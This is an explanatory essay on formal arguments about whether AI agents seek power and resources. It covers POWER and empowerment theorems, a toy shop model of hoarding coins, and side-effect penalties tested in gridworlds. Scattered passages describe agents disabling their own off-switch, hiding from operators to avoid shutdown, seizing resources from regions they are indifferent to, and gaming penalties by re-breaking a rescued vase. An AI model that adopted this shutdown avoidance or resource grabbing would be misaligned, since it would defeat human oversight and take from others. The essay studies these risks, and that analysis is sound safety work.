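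If moving left in the video game *Pac-Man* means meeting a ghost and freezing the game on its final screen, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings, then most reward functions make it best not to go left. Hardly any of these reward functions resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach beyond optimal agents to many "retargetable" procedures, which roughly means that changing a setting such as the goal can redirect them towards other outcomes.

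### What follows for resources

None of these theorems involves resources. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Their fork applies to a coin only if taking the coin and leaving it lead to separate futures. For example, the robot could choose between two one-way corridors that both end at a gate that a coin opens, and that are identical except that one contains a coin. For most goals, the corridor with the coin is then the better choice. The nine-cell floor has no such fork, because the robot can always come back for the coin.

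POWER can even fall when the robot picks up the coin. This happens in a version without the flag and the gate, where the robot cannot put the coin down. Before it takes the coin, the robot can settle in any of eight cells without the coin or any of nine with it. These 17 lasting choices give a patient robot a POWER of about 17/18. After it takes the coin, only the nine choices with the coin remain, and its POWER is 9/10.

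More generally, the definition implies that in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, no action can raise an agent's POWER on average. Delay no longer matters to the agent, so anything it could achieve after an action it could already achieve before, by taking that action first. The best it can do is avoid losing POWER. A perfectly patient agent rewarded for POWER would therefore take a coin only if it might lose the chance by waiting.

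The same counting can favour spending. Suppose a robot that keeps its coin must settle in one of two cells, while a robot that pays at the gate can settle in any of five rooms beyond it. Paying is then better for most goals.

Turner and colleagues prove that agents do not always tend to move towards states with more POWER. Most agents may not go out of their way to reach a state, even if it has more resources and more POWER.

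Their counterexample has the same structure as a choice of schools. A student can go to college and then enter either of two careers, or go to trade school and then either enter a third career or go on to college. A career lasts forever. Only careers carry rewards, and all three rewards are drawn from the same uniform distribution.

| With $\gamma = 0.9$ | POWER |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a school | 0.68 |
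| At trade school | 0.70 |
| At college | 0.67 |
| In a career | 0.50 |

Going to trade school raises the student's POWER, and going to college lowers it. Yet two times out of three, the best career is one of the two that need college, and the best plan is then to go there directly, since trade school would only delay it. So for most goals, the best step is the one that lowers POWER. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few goals that gain a lot can raise, while "most goals" is a count of how many favour each choice. The agent's starting point also matters, because a state with many options may not be on the direct route from there to what most goals reward.

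### A model with resources in it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares build resources into their model as a pool that the agent divides among regions. Each region can be in various states. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region, and it depends only on the final state of the universe. The agent knows how the universe works and chooses the best feasible plan. It gets no utility from holding resources, including any left at the end.

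The theorems turn on what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that returns everything it borrows and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they repay the energy that went into them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that its utility does not depend on what happens there:

- If a cheap lunch in that region fits alongside an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
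- If the extra resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- The second conclusion still holds when the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's own state could matter to it.

The paper's illustration is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, or it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, and the agent cares about only one, which contains four 0s. If it leaves the other region alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits to set the other two to 1. If it burns all four bits in the other region, it can set all four of its own to 1. Benson-Tilsen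 and Soares prove that the agent will burn all the bits, or all but one, in a region to which it is indifferent, as long as the regions it cares about start with at least as many 0s in total as one region has bits.

That condition affects whether the agent would keep acquiring resources without limit. If the region it cares about contained only two 0s, two units of energy would be enough to achieve its goal. The agent would neither gain nor lose by burning the remaining bits next door, so the model does not determine whether those bits survive. The agent takes energy in order to spend it, and has no reason to take more once it has no further use for it.

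In this model, the agent has no reason to disturb a region when extracting resources there would use more than it yields, or when the yield would not improve anything the agent values. It may also leave the region alone if it values what is there more than what it could gain elsewhere. Abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to make it do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine could take the resources of both Earth and space, in reply to the suggestion that it would ignore Earth because space holds so much more. Sunlight alone brings each square metre of land around ten million joules a day. The agent trades with a region's inhabitants only if trade brings it more than force would.

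Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible but unsurprising, since people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning. He also points out that the weight on each region is an input to the model, presumably set by the designers. If they gave the region where humans live a large weight, the agent would move resources into it, but the weight would not make the agent leave the region as it is. In the bit universe, the agent sets nearly every remaining bit of a region it values to 1, whatever the inhabitants might have preferred. The designers would have to specify the right values for the region as well as a high weight, and the theorems do not show how hard that is.

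The model also has no rivals who respond to the agent's acquisitions, except as part of an environment that the agent can already predict.

### Can anyone rank options without knowing the goal?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If a resource widens that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want it and take at least a small risk to get it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and in those cases there may be no fact about which option gives more power.

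Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. If the four values are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, both options are worth 0.6 on average. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict agents' choices when we know almost nothing about their goals. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has chosen the distribution of goals.

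Tarsney's own reply is that the gaps disappear at extreme levels of power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty would be in nearly the best possible position for every goal, so most agents would give up a lot to get there. This helps predict the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining such control, but it is much less useful for an agent among many others of similar strength, where bids for power are risky and rule out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life.

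Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but distinguishes this from the claim that agents will seek it. Money would help with most of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person will pursue it. Most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity requires the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes this.

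Two of his objections bear on the symmetry theorems. In the first, he adds a place called Dreamland to the world with two rooms. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among a huge number of states there, and in all of them it does something harmless such as counting sheep. By the counting argument, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over both rooms, so a designer could apparently make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland.

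The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, which makes Dreamland hardly better than shutdown. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but thinks it abandons the method of counting states. It certainly requires more than counting. One can still argue that many goals depend on which future an active agent brings about, while few depend on how many sheep it counts. But that is a claim about what goals are like, and it doesn't follow from any symmetry of the environment.

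His second objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about how the agent will behave. The values of someone who helps an old lady across the street can be reversed on paper, but no ordinary upbringing would have come close to producing the reversed values. Training may likewise make some reward functions far more likely than their shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

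Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't establish how likely power-seeking is, and the claim that agents would seek resources in particular has even less support. Thorstad notes that there is almost no argument for the step from keeping options open to taking resources. He cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

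### Options as a means and options as the reward

The agents in all these theorems have a fixed goal, even when nobody knows what it is. They do not try to increase POWER, which is a score the theorist computes. If such an agent collects coins, it does so in order to spend them on something that serves its goal.

Rewarding an agent directly for acquiring the means to a goal can produce quite different behavior. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

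An agent rewarded for having options may also fail by never using them. Suppose the student receives a reward every turn equal to the POWER of the current state, and can stay enrolled indefinitely. With the numbers in the table, the student goes to trade school, earns 0.70 a turn and never graduates, because every career would cut the reward to 0.50. A student who wanted the best career would have left after one turn. The first student keeps all three careers open by never choosing one, which looks much like hoarding even though the student has no money.

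## Does having more options require having more resources?

A student who never graduates keeps three careers open without owning anything. But people who expect option-maximizing agents to hoard are usually thinking of money or energy, and everyday judgement seems to support them. Salge, Glackin and Polani begin their introduction to empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. They expect people to say yes, even with no bottle to open, just as people would rather be rich than poor. They explain both preferences as a desire to be prepared.

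Getting from this preference to an agent that gathers resources without end takes five premises:

1. Extra resources never remove options.
2. Extra resources add outcomes that the agent can reach within its horizon.
3. The added outcomes differ in the variables that the agent observes.
4. Gathering and carrying resources cost fewer options than they bring.
5. Being able to get a resource when needed is not as good as already having it.

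If all five held for every further unit, an agent rewarded for its options would always gain by acquiring one more.

### A shop with two goods

In a hypothetical example, an agent enters a shop with $m$ coins and stays for five steps. At each step it can wait or spend one coin on a unit of good A or good B. At the end the agent observes only the goods it has bought.

Nothing here involves chance, so the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different bundles it could end up with. With three coins it can buy nothing (one bundle), one unit (two bundles), two units (three) or three units (four), which makes ten bundles. In general the number is

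$$\binom{\min(m,5)+2}{2}$$

| Coins held | Reachable bundles | Empowerment in bits | Added by the last coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.91 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.39 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 21 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | 4.39 | 0 |

A stock reward of one point per coin would give 5 points to the agent with five coins and 100 to the agent with a hundred, but both agents have the same empowerment.

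### Coins that get in the way

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on the first premise when they write that resources "are never detrimental". This is true by construction in their model, because the agent may leave any resource unallocated, and whatever it leaves carries over unchanged to the next step. The same is true in the shop, where an agent with six coins can do everything an agent with five can do and keep the sixth.

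Likewise, giving an agent an additional action sequence can't lower its empowerment, because channel capacity is calculated for the most informative mix of sequences, which can give the new one a probability of zero. But this assumes that the old sequences still have the same effects. On the nine-cell floor, their effects changed when the robot picked up a coin that it could not put down, which left it with fewer reachable outcomes.

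The agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* live in a simulated world of blocks and can carry only one block at a time. An agent with empty hands picks up a neighbouring block by interacting with it. An agent that already has a block must first use a turn to place or destroy it. One turn is a small part of the 15 steps that these agents look ahead, but it would take up the whole of a one-step horizon.

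So the first premise holds for resources that an agent can ignore or discard without any downside. Money in a bank account comes close to this, unlike a herd of cattle, which has to be looked after.

### Why the sixth coin adds nothing

The sixth coin does no harm, but it adds no options because the agent has only five chances to spend. The second premise therefore fails for the sixth coin and every later one. A longer horizon raises the limit but doesn't remove it. With 100 steps, for example, up to 100 coins add options.

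Each coin also adds less than the one before it. The $k$-th coin multiplies the number of bundles by $(k+2)/k$, so it adds $\log_2(1+2/k)$ bits. The hundredth coin adds about 0.03 bits and the thousandth about 0.003. A patient agent with a horizon of a thousand steps therefore has a reason to collect a thousand coins, but the reason is very weak for most of them. If fetching each coin reduced its reward by the equivalent of 0.01 bits, the agent would stop at 287.

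Thorstad notes that most people would decline to dominate the world even if they expected to succeed, because they find the prospect unappealing. An agent rewarded only for options has no such distaste, so any limit on its acquisitions has to come from how it counts options or from what it must give up to acquire more.

The limit of five coins depends on the horizon and on how fast the agent can spend. If the shop let the agent buy any number of units in a single step, every coin would add some bundles. The gains would still shrink according to the same formula, so doubling a large stock would add about two bits.

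Salge, Glackin and Polani describe a similar pattern for continuous actions. In their model an agent acts on the world through several channels at once, and has a limited amount of power to divide among them. The capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_1,P_2,\dots} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_i P_i), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P$$

where $P_i$ is the power given to channel $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly that channel responds. The best plan gives power to the most responsive channel first. Once the return there has fallen to what the next channel offers, the plan divides any further power between the two.

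Suppose two channels have $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1/4$. The first three units of power all go to the first channel and give 1 bit. With 15 units, the best division is nine for the first channel and six for the second, which gives 2.32 bits. Five times the power therefore gives a little over twice the empowerment. Empowerment keeps growing without limit as power increases, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

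Returns do not always diminish, however. Suppose the five-step shop also sells a third good for 20 coins. The sixth to nineteenth coins still add nothing. The twentieth adds 0.07 bits because the agent can now buy the expensive good, and each of the next four adds more than the one before, up to 0.22 bits for the twenty-fourth. The agent can now use up to 100 coins, enough to buy the expensive good at every step. An agent with five coins would see a reason to save more only if it looked more than one coin ahead.

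### Coins that buy nothing the agent observes

If the agent in the shop observes only its position, coins don't increase its options. It stands in the same place whatever it buys, so it has one outcome, or zero bits, however many coins it has. The goods play the same role here as the invisible box did earlier. Coins would matter if they paid for something that changed the agent's position, such as a bus ride.

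*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* uses this kind of restriction in its block world. It counts an agent's possible futures by the agent's location alone, even though the agent can carry a block and rearrange the landscape. Holding a block therefore raises the agent's score only if the block helps it reach more places.

A sixth coin adds nothing even if the agent observes its coins. If it observes both its goods and its remaining coins, the number of outcomes is the same as when it observes only its goods, because it knows how many coins it started with and can work out the remainder from what it bought. If it observes only its remaining coins, it can distinguish at most six outcomes, from having spent nothing to having spent five coins, which gives 2.58 bits.

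In that last case the coins bring empowerment only because the agent can get rid of them. If it could see its purse but never spend, it would have zero bits of empowerment, however full the purse was. A stock reward would still be at its highest if the purse was full enough. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes a more general version of this check, in which an agent with only one available action has zero empowerment at every horizon, even if its world keeps changing.

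A more detailed record makes the first few coins more valuable. If the agent observes what it bought and when it bought each unit, five coins give it 243 distinguishable histories, or 7.92 bits. The first coin adds 3.46 bits, since the agent can spend it on either good at any of five moments or keep it. The fifth adds only 0.20 bits, and the sixth still adds nothing.

The value of an extra coin also depends on how many kinds of goods are for sale. If the shop sells $g$ goods at one coin each and the agent observes them all, the $k$-th coin adds $\log_2(1+g/k)$ bits, as long as the agent has time to spend it. The fifth coin adds 0.49 bits with two goods, 1.58 bits with ten, and zero with none. This is why the definition of a resource should include convertibility, and why an option-maximizer values money more than a heap of identical bricks, unless it counts each arrangement of the bricks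 as a separate option.

### A free pile of coins

So far the agent has been given its coins. Suppose instead that it starts with none but stands beside a free pile, and that picking up a coin takes one of its five steps. It can pick up two coins and buy two units, with one step to spare. That gives it six possible bundles, or 2.58 bits, the same as if it had entered an ordinary shop with two coins.

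| Coins in hand | Bits with no pile | Bits beside the pile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

An agent rewarded on every turn for its empowerment over the next five steps would, if it planned ahead, collect five coins and then stop. Gathering them has no downside here, because the alternative is to stand and wait.

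An agent that looks only one turn ahead might stop sooner, because picking up the second coin does not raise its score and so is no better than waiting. If it broke ties at random, as the agents in the block world do, it would eventually pick up the second coin and then have a reason to take the third. Above five coins, it would be indifferent between taking another coin, waiting and buying something, since each would leave it with at least five.

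Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems leave out this competition between gathering resources and using them. Their agent chooses an action in every region of its universe at every step, so collecting energy in one region does not delay its work in another. It also cares only about the final state and can add more steps to its plan. If the agent in the shop had unlimited time, the pile would give it every option that a full purse would.

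Carrying coins can also reduce the agent's options. Suppose their weight slows the agent, so that it loses one of its five steps for every three coins it carries at the start. It then has 3.91 bits with four coins and 3.32 with six. With fifteen, it is too heavily loaded to buy anything and has zero bits unless it can drop some. The first and fourth premises both fail here, and the best stock is four or five coins.

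### Access and possession

With five steps, holding five coins is worth 1.81 bits more than standing beside the pile with none. The gap approaches 2 bits as the number of steps grows, with small fluctuations between odd and even numbers, and is 1.96 bits at 100 steps. It approaches 2 bits because an agent that has to fetch its coins spends half its time fetching and can make only half as many purchases. With two goods, that allows about a quarter as many bundles, and a factor of four is 2 bits.

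Owning coins is therefore better in this version of the shop, and the fifth premise holds, but the advantage has a limit. At 100 steps, the agent with a full purse has 12.33 bits of empowerment and the agent beside the pile has 10.37, so an agent that owns no coins can still get most of the empowerment that coins provide.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly the agent can use the resources it has access to. If it can pick up all the coins it needs in one step, it loses only that step, and the gap is 0.49 bits with a horizon of five and 0.03 bits with a horizon of 100. If the shop takes payment directly from the pile, there is no gap. People treat electricity in roughly this way, since they don't stockpile batteries when they have a reliable wall socket.

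Access to the pile gives the agent fewer options when the pile is farther away. If the pile is two steps away, the agent has time to fetch and spend only one coin, which gives it 1.58 bits. If the pile is four steps away, the agent can reach it but has no time left to take a coin and spend it, so the pile adds nothing. Possessing the coins would also be a bigger advantage if rivals might take the pile first.

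An option-maximizer might thus fill its pockets from a pile of coins or stay near the pile. In the example it fills its pockets, but it would gain almost nothing by doing so if fetching coins were fast. A stock reward, however, gives the agent nothing for a pile that it could use at any moment but does not own.

### Writing a budget into the channel

Tsiokos gives a general way to include resources when computing empowerment. Each action $a$ has a cost $c(a)$, and a ledger $r(s_0)$ records what the agent has at the start. A sequence of $H$ actions counts as feasible only if

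$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(a_t) \le r(s_0)$$

Feasible empowerment is the capacity of the channel when the agent may use only these sequences. In the shop, a simple case, buying costs 1, waiting costs 0, and the ledger starts at $m$.

This rule is easy to calculate, but it gives no value to access to resources. An agent with no coins standing beside the free pile has an initial budget of zero, so the rule excludes every sequence that includes a purchase, even those where the agent picks up a coin first. The agent's feasible empowerment is therefore 0 bits, although it can reach six bundles. The rule makes the fifth premise true by definition, and a designer who used it as a reward would push an agent to possess coins only because the rule leaves out coins the agent could pick up later.

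Tsiokos acknowledges that the rule's figure can be too high or too low when the agent's resources are replenished along the way. An agent that starts with no coins and earns one at the end of every step could make four purchases in five steps, which corresponds to 3.91 bits. A calculation based on its initial budget gives zero.

The alternative is to check the budget at every step. In *Capacity Analysis of Discrete Energy Harvesting Channels*, Mao and Hassibi (2016) study a radio-like transmitter that works this way. It stores energy from a random outside source in a battery of limited size, and at each step it can send only a symbol that needs no more energy than the battery holds. What it can send therefore depends on everything it has sent and harvested before, which makes the capacity hard to calculate. Mao and Hassibi derive a series of upper and lower bounds on it.

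A stepwise rule also shows when storage is unnecessary. An agent that earns one coin per step can get its 3.91 bits with a purse that holds only one coin, since it can't spend faster than it earns. If the income arrived irregularly, a bigger purse would help it through the steps without income.

Tsiokos tests feasible empowerment in a small simulated world where an agent moves around a ring, sometimes suffers damage and can pay for repairs. The median two-step empowerment is 1.66 bits with action costs and 0.79 bits without them. For a given state and channel, removing a restriction on the agent's action sequences can never reduce capacity. The two set-ups must therefore differ in something besides the budget, so comparing them does not measure what a budget is worth.

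### When a larger reserve pays

In the five-step shop, no coin beyond the fifth was useful, but the agent used coins only for purchases. Suppose instead that the coins are units of energy, and each step uses one unit whether the agent buys or waits. A step with a purchase then uses two units in total. Five steps with $q$ purchases use $5+q$ units, so an agent with $m$ units can complete only the sequences with $q \le m-5$.

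With fewer than five units, the agent can't complete five steps, even by waiting, so its feasible empowerment is zero. With five, it can only wait. A sixth unit raises its feasible empowerment to 1.58 bits, and a tenth raises it to 4.39. More generally, if each step drains $u$ units, a larger stock can add options over $n$ steps until it reaches $n(1+u)$ units. Holding more than $n$ units is therefore useful whenever the stock drains without being refilled.

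An eleventh unit adds nothing to the five-step score, but it may still help an agent that plans further ahead than the five steps over which it counts options. Suppose the agent receives its feasible empowerment as a reward every turn, discounts the future with $\gamma = 0.9$, and has no income. It loses one unit per turn even if it buys nothing. With eleven units instead of ten, it keeps the full 4.39 bits for one more turn, and its discounted total reward is 3.04 bits higher.

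Each unit after that adds 0.9 times as many bits as the one before. The thirtieth adds 0.41 bits and the hundredth about 0.0003. This is the only version of the example in which every further unit adds something, so without a penalty for gathering, the agent would have a reason to gather without limit. Any fixed penalty per unit would stop it at some point. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per unit, it would stop at 65 units.

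The agent has no reason to hoard if it receives resources as fast as it uses them. If sunlight supplies the one unit it uses per step, a stock of five is enough again, however far ahead the agent plans. Without that supply, the agent hoards because its stock shrinks at every step.

Running out of energy matters to an option-maximizer because an agent that has stopped working has no options. Tsiokos's ring world simulation illustrates this with repairs. A state counts as viable if the agent will always have enough energy for some action that keeps it safe, whatever random events occur. Tsiokos varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the energy needed for a repair from 0 to 7 units. As damage became more likely and repairs required more energy, the number of viable states fell from as many as 56 to none, and median empowerment fell from as much as 2.32 bits to zero. Part of the fall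 in empowerment follows from its definition, because Tsiokos sets it to zero when no viable state exists. But the simulation shows how upkeep can use energy that would otherwise have given the agent more options.

### More options without more coins

Even where another coin would help, the agent may be able to gain as many options by getting information instead. Suppose it has one coin and hasn't read the labels on the shop's two buttons, so either button is equally likely to give good A. The agent can choose whether to buy but not which good it gets, so it has 1 bit. If it read the labels, it could choose reliably among three outcomes, which is 1.58 bits. Reading them adds 0.58 bits, as much as the fourth coin adds in the ordinary shop, and uses nothing up.

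In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves a similar result about information. Getting information before choosing can never reduce what an agent can bring about, as long as it gives nothing up to get it. The agent still has the same actions available afterwards, and if it ignores the information, each action leads to the same overall probabilities of outcomes as before.

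Greater skill can also give an agent more options without more resources. In one experiment, Tsiokos made all actions free and varied only how reliably the agent's moves worked. Median empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.34 at the highest. In another, Tsiokos kept budgets, costs and noise the same but let the effect of a move depend on when the agent made it, so that moving right and then left could end somewhere different from moving left and then right. This raised median empowerment from 1.12 to 1.66 bits over two steps but made no difference over one.

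A better position and more power can each give an agent more options, so one can substitute for the other. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe a simulated pendulum whose controller always picks the push that leads to the highest expected empowerment. With a weak motor, the pendulum typically swings up and balances upright, where small pushes have large effects. With a stronger motor, it sometimes stays hanging at the bottom because it can get everywhere it needs to from there. Power in this example means how hard the motor can push, not how much fuel is stored, but the trade-off is the same. An agent with little power can gain options by moving to a better position. Whether it would do better to gather more power depends on how far away that position is and how hard it is to get more power.

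## Preserving options compared with increasing them

Empowerment is an option-increasing reward: an agent earns more of it by gaining options, however many it already has. An option-preserving reward only discourages the agent from losing options it would otherwise have had. It is usually a penalty that the designer subtracts from the reward for some task. Unlike empowerment, it needs a baseline, which is the situation whose options serve as the standard of comparison.

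Researchers developed option-preserving rewards to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because its task specification didn't mention vases. These rewards also affect resources.

### Relative reachability

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed a penalty for making states harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

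$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the agent's current state $c$ with a baseline state $b$ and averages the losses over all $N$ states in the world:

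$$\text{Loss}(c,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\{0,\ R(b;s) - R(c;s)\}$$

Because the penalty takes the maximum with zero, a state that becomes easier to reach earns the agent nothing and can't make up for another that becomes harder to reach. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, it walks around a vase, because the detour is short, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

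Penalizing a fall in empowerment would not have the same effect, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy one thing and replace it with another without changing its empowerment.

The baseline can be the agent's starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything (the inaction baseline), or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

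### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted total the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

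$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent's reward is its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, which is first divided by a scale such as the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. POWER also uses many goals, but it averages across them, so a gain for one goal can cancel a loss for another. The penalty uses absolute values, so gains and losses both increase it.

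Turner and colleagues give an example of why an agent might be penalized for becoming more capable. Their agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding from its operators would leave it better able to pursue nearly every goal than being switched off would. A penalty on all changes in that ability discourages hiding, but a penalty on losses alone would not.

### A pile of fuel

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot rolls down a one-way road toward a pile of fuel. It already has enough fuel to make its delivery and then settle in any of four towns. With the fuel from the pile, it could settle in any of eight, including the same four. Taking the fuel causes no delay. If the robot does nothing, it rolls past the pile and can't come back for the fuel later.

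The table shows the effect of taking the fuel compared with doing nothing. The robot is patient, and each auxiliary reward function gives every outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. The penalties are averages before any weighting or scaling.

| Reward | Counting only the town | Counting the town and the pile |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Rises from 2 to 3 bits | Rises from 2 to 3 bits |
| Relative reachability | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 |
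| Attainable utility preservation | Penalty of 0.09 | Penalty of 0.16 |

Empowerment favours taking the fuel because it doubles the number of outcomes within reach.

Relative reachability neither penalizes nor rewards taking the fuel if only the town counts, since the robot loses no town and gets no credit for the four new ones. If the pile counts too, there are 16 combinations of town and pile. Taking the fuel rules out the four in which the robot settles in a nearby town and the pile is still there, so the penalty is 4/16.

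Attainable utility preservation discourages taking the fuel either way. The best of four random rewards averages 4/5 and the best of eight averages 8/9, so the robot's ability rises by about 0.09, and the penalty applies to this rise as it would to a loss. The robot would still take the fuel if it needed the fuel for its delivery and the task reward outweighed the penalty.

The objection to taking fuel largely disappears if the robot can return to the pile at any time, because it can then reach all eight towns whether or not it takes the fuel now. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, having the fuel one turn sooner raises the value of a goal that needs it by only about 0.4%. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalizes having the fuel only to the extent that having it is better than being able to get it later.

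Turner and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal to penalize empowerment itself, on the grounds that an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. They object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. A robot with this penalty would leave the fuel, but would also prefer a road to one town over a road to four towns.

### How the baseline can reverse the result

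The table uses doing nothing as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the starting state, both option-preserving rewards favour taking the fuel, even though the robot doesn't need it. Before the robot reaches the pile, it can still get to all eight towns. If it rolls past, it can no longer reach four of them, and relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 when only towns count. If it takes the fuel, there is no penalty.

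Experiments have produced a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal cell and can do so equally fast with or without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, they could no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish. Agents with either inaction baseline left the sushi alone.

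In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise inaction baseline removed this incentive because the agent is penalized only once, when it rescues the vase.

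Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid.

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on a belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
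| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the inaction baseline. When Turner and colleagues gave attainable utility preservation the same baseline, it failed the vase test. When they made it penalize only losses, it failed the off-switch test. They therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Penalizing gains made the agent accept being switched off, and it also discourages the delivery robot from taking fuel. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can also hinder improvements that people want.

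The auxiliary reward functions were random, and five were enough in the world with the crate. This suggests that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together, at least in worlds this small. None of the gridworlds contains a resource that the agent can store and use up, so the results for the fuel pile follow from the formulas, not from these experiments.

### Objections to doing nothing as a standard

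Sometimes doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. A penalty measured against doing nothing would therefore not deter the agent from spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but concede that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

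Delayed effects cause another difficulty. When an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase too. Both research groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing for some time after each choice, and compare the results.

This repair also has a drawback. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing online as Vika, 2020) describes the choice of baseline as a tradeoff. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad, but undoing some effects is good. Suppose the robot has opened a valve and fuel is running out onto the road. Closing the valve would leave the robot with more fuel than doing nothing, so attainable utility preservation with a stepwise baseline may penalize it for stopping a leak it caused.

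### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impossible in large worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a game for testing side effects, argues that both penalties needed more research before they could be used in large, changing environments. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells next to it.

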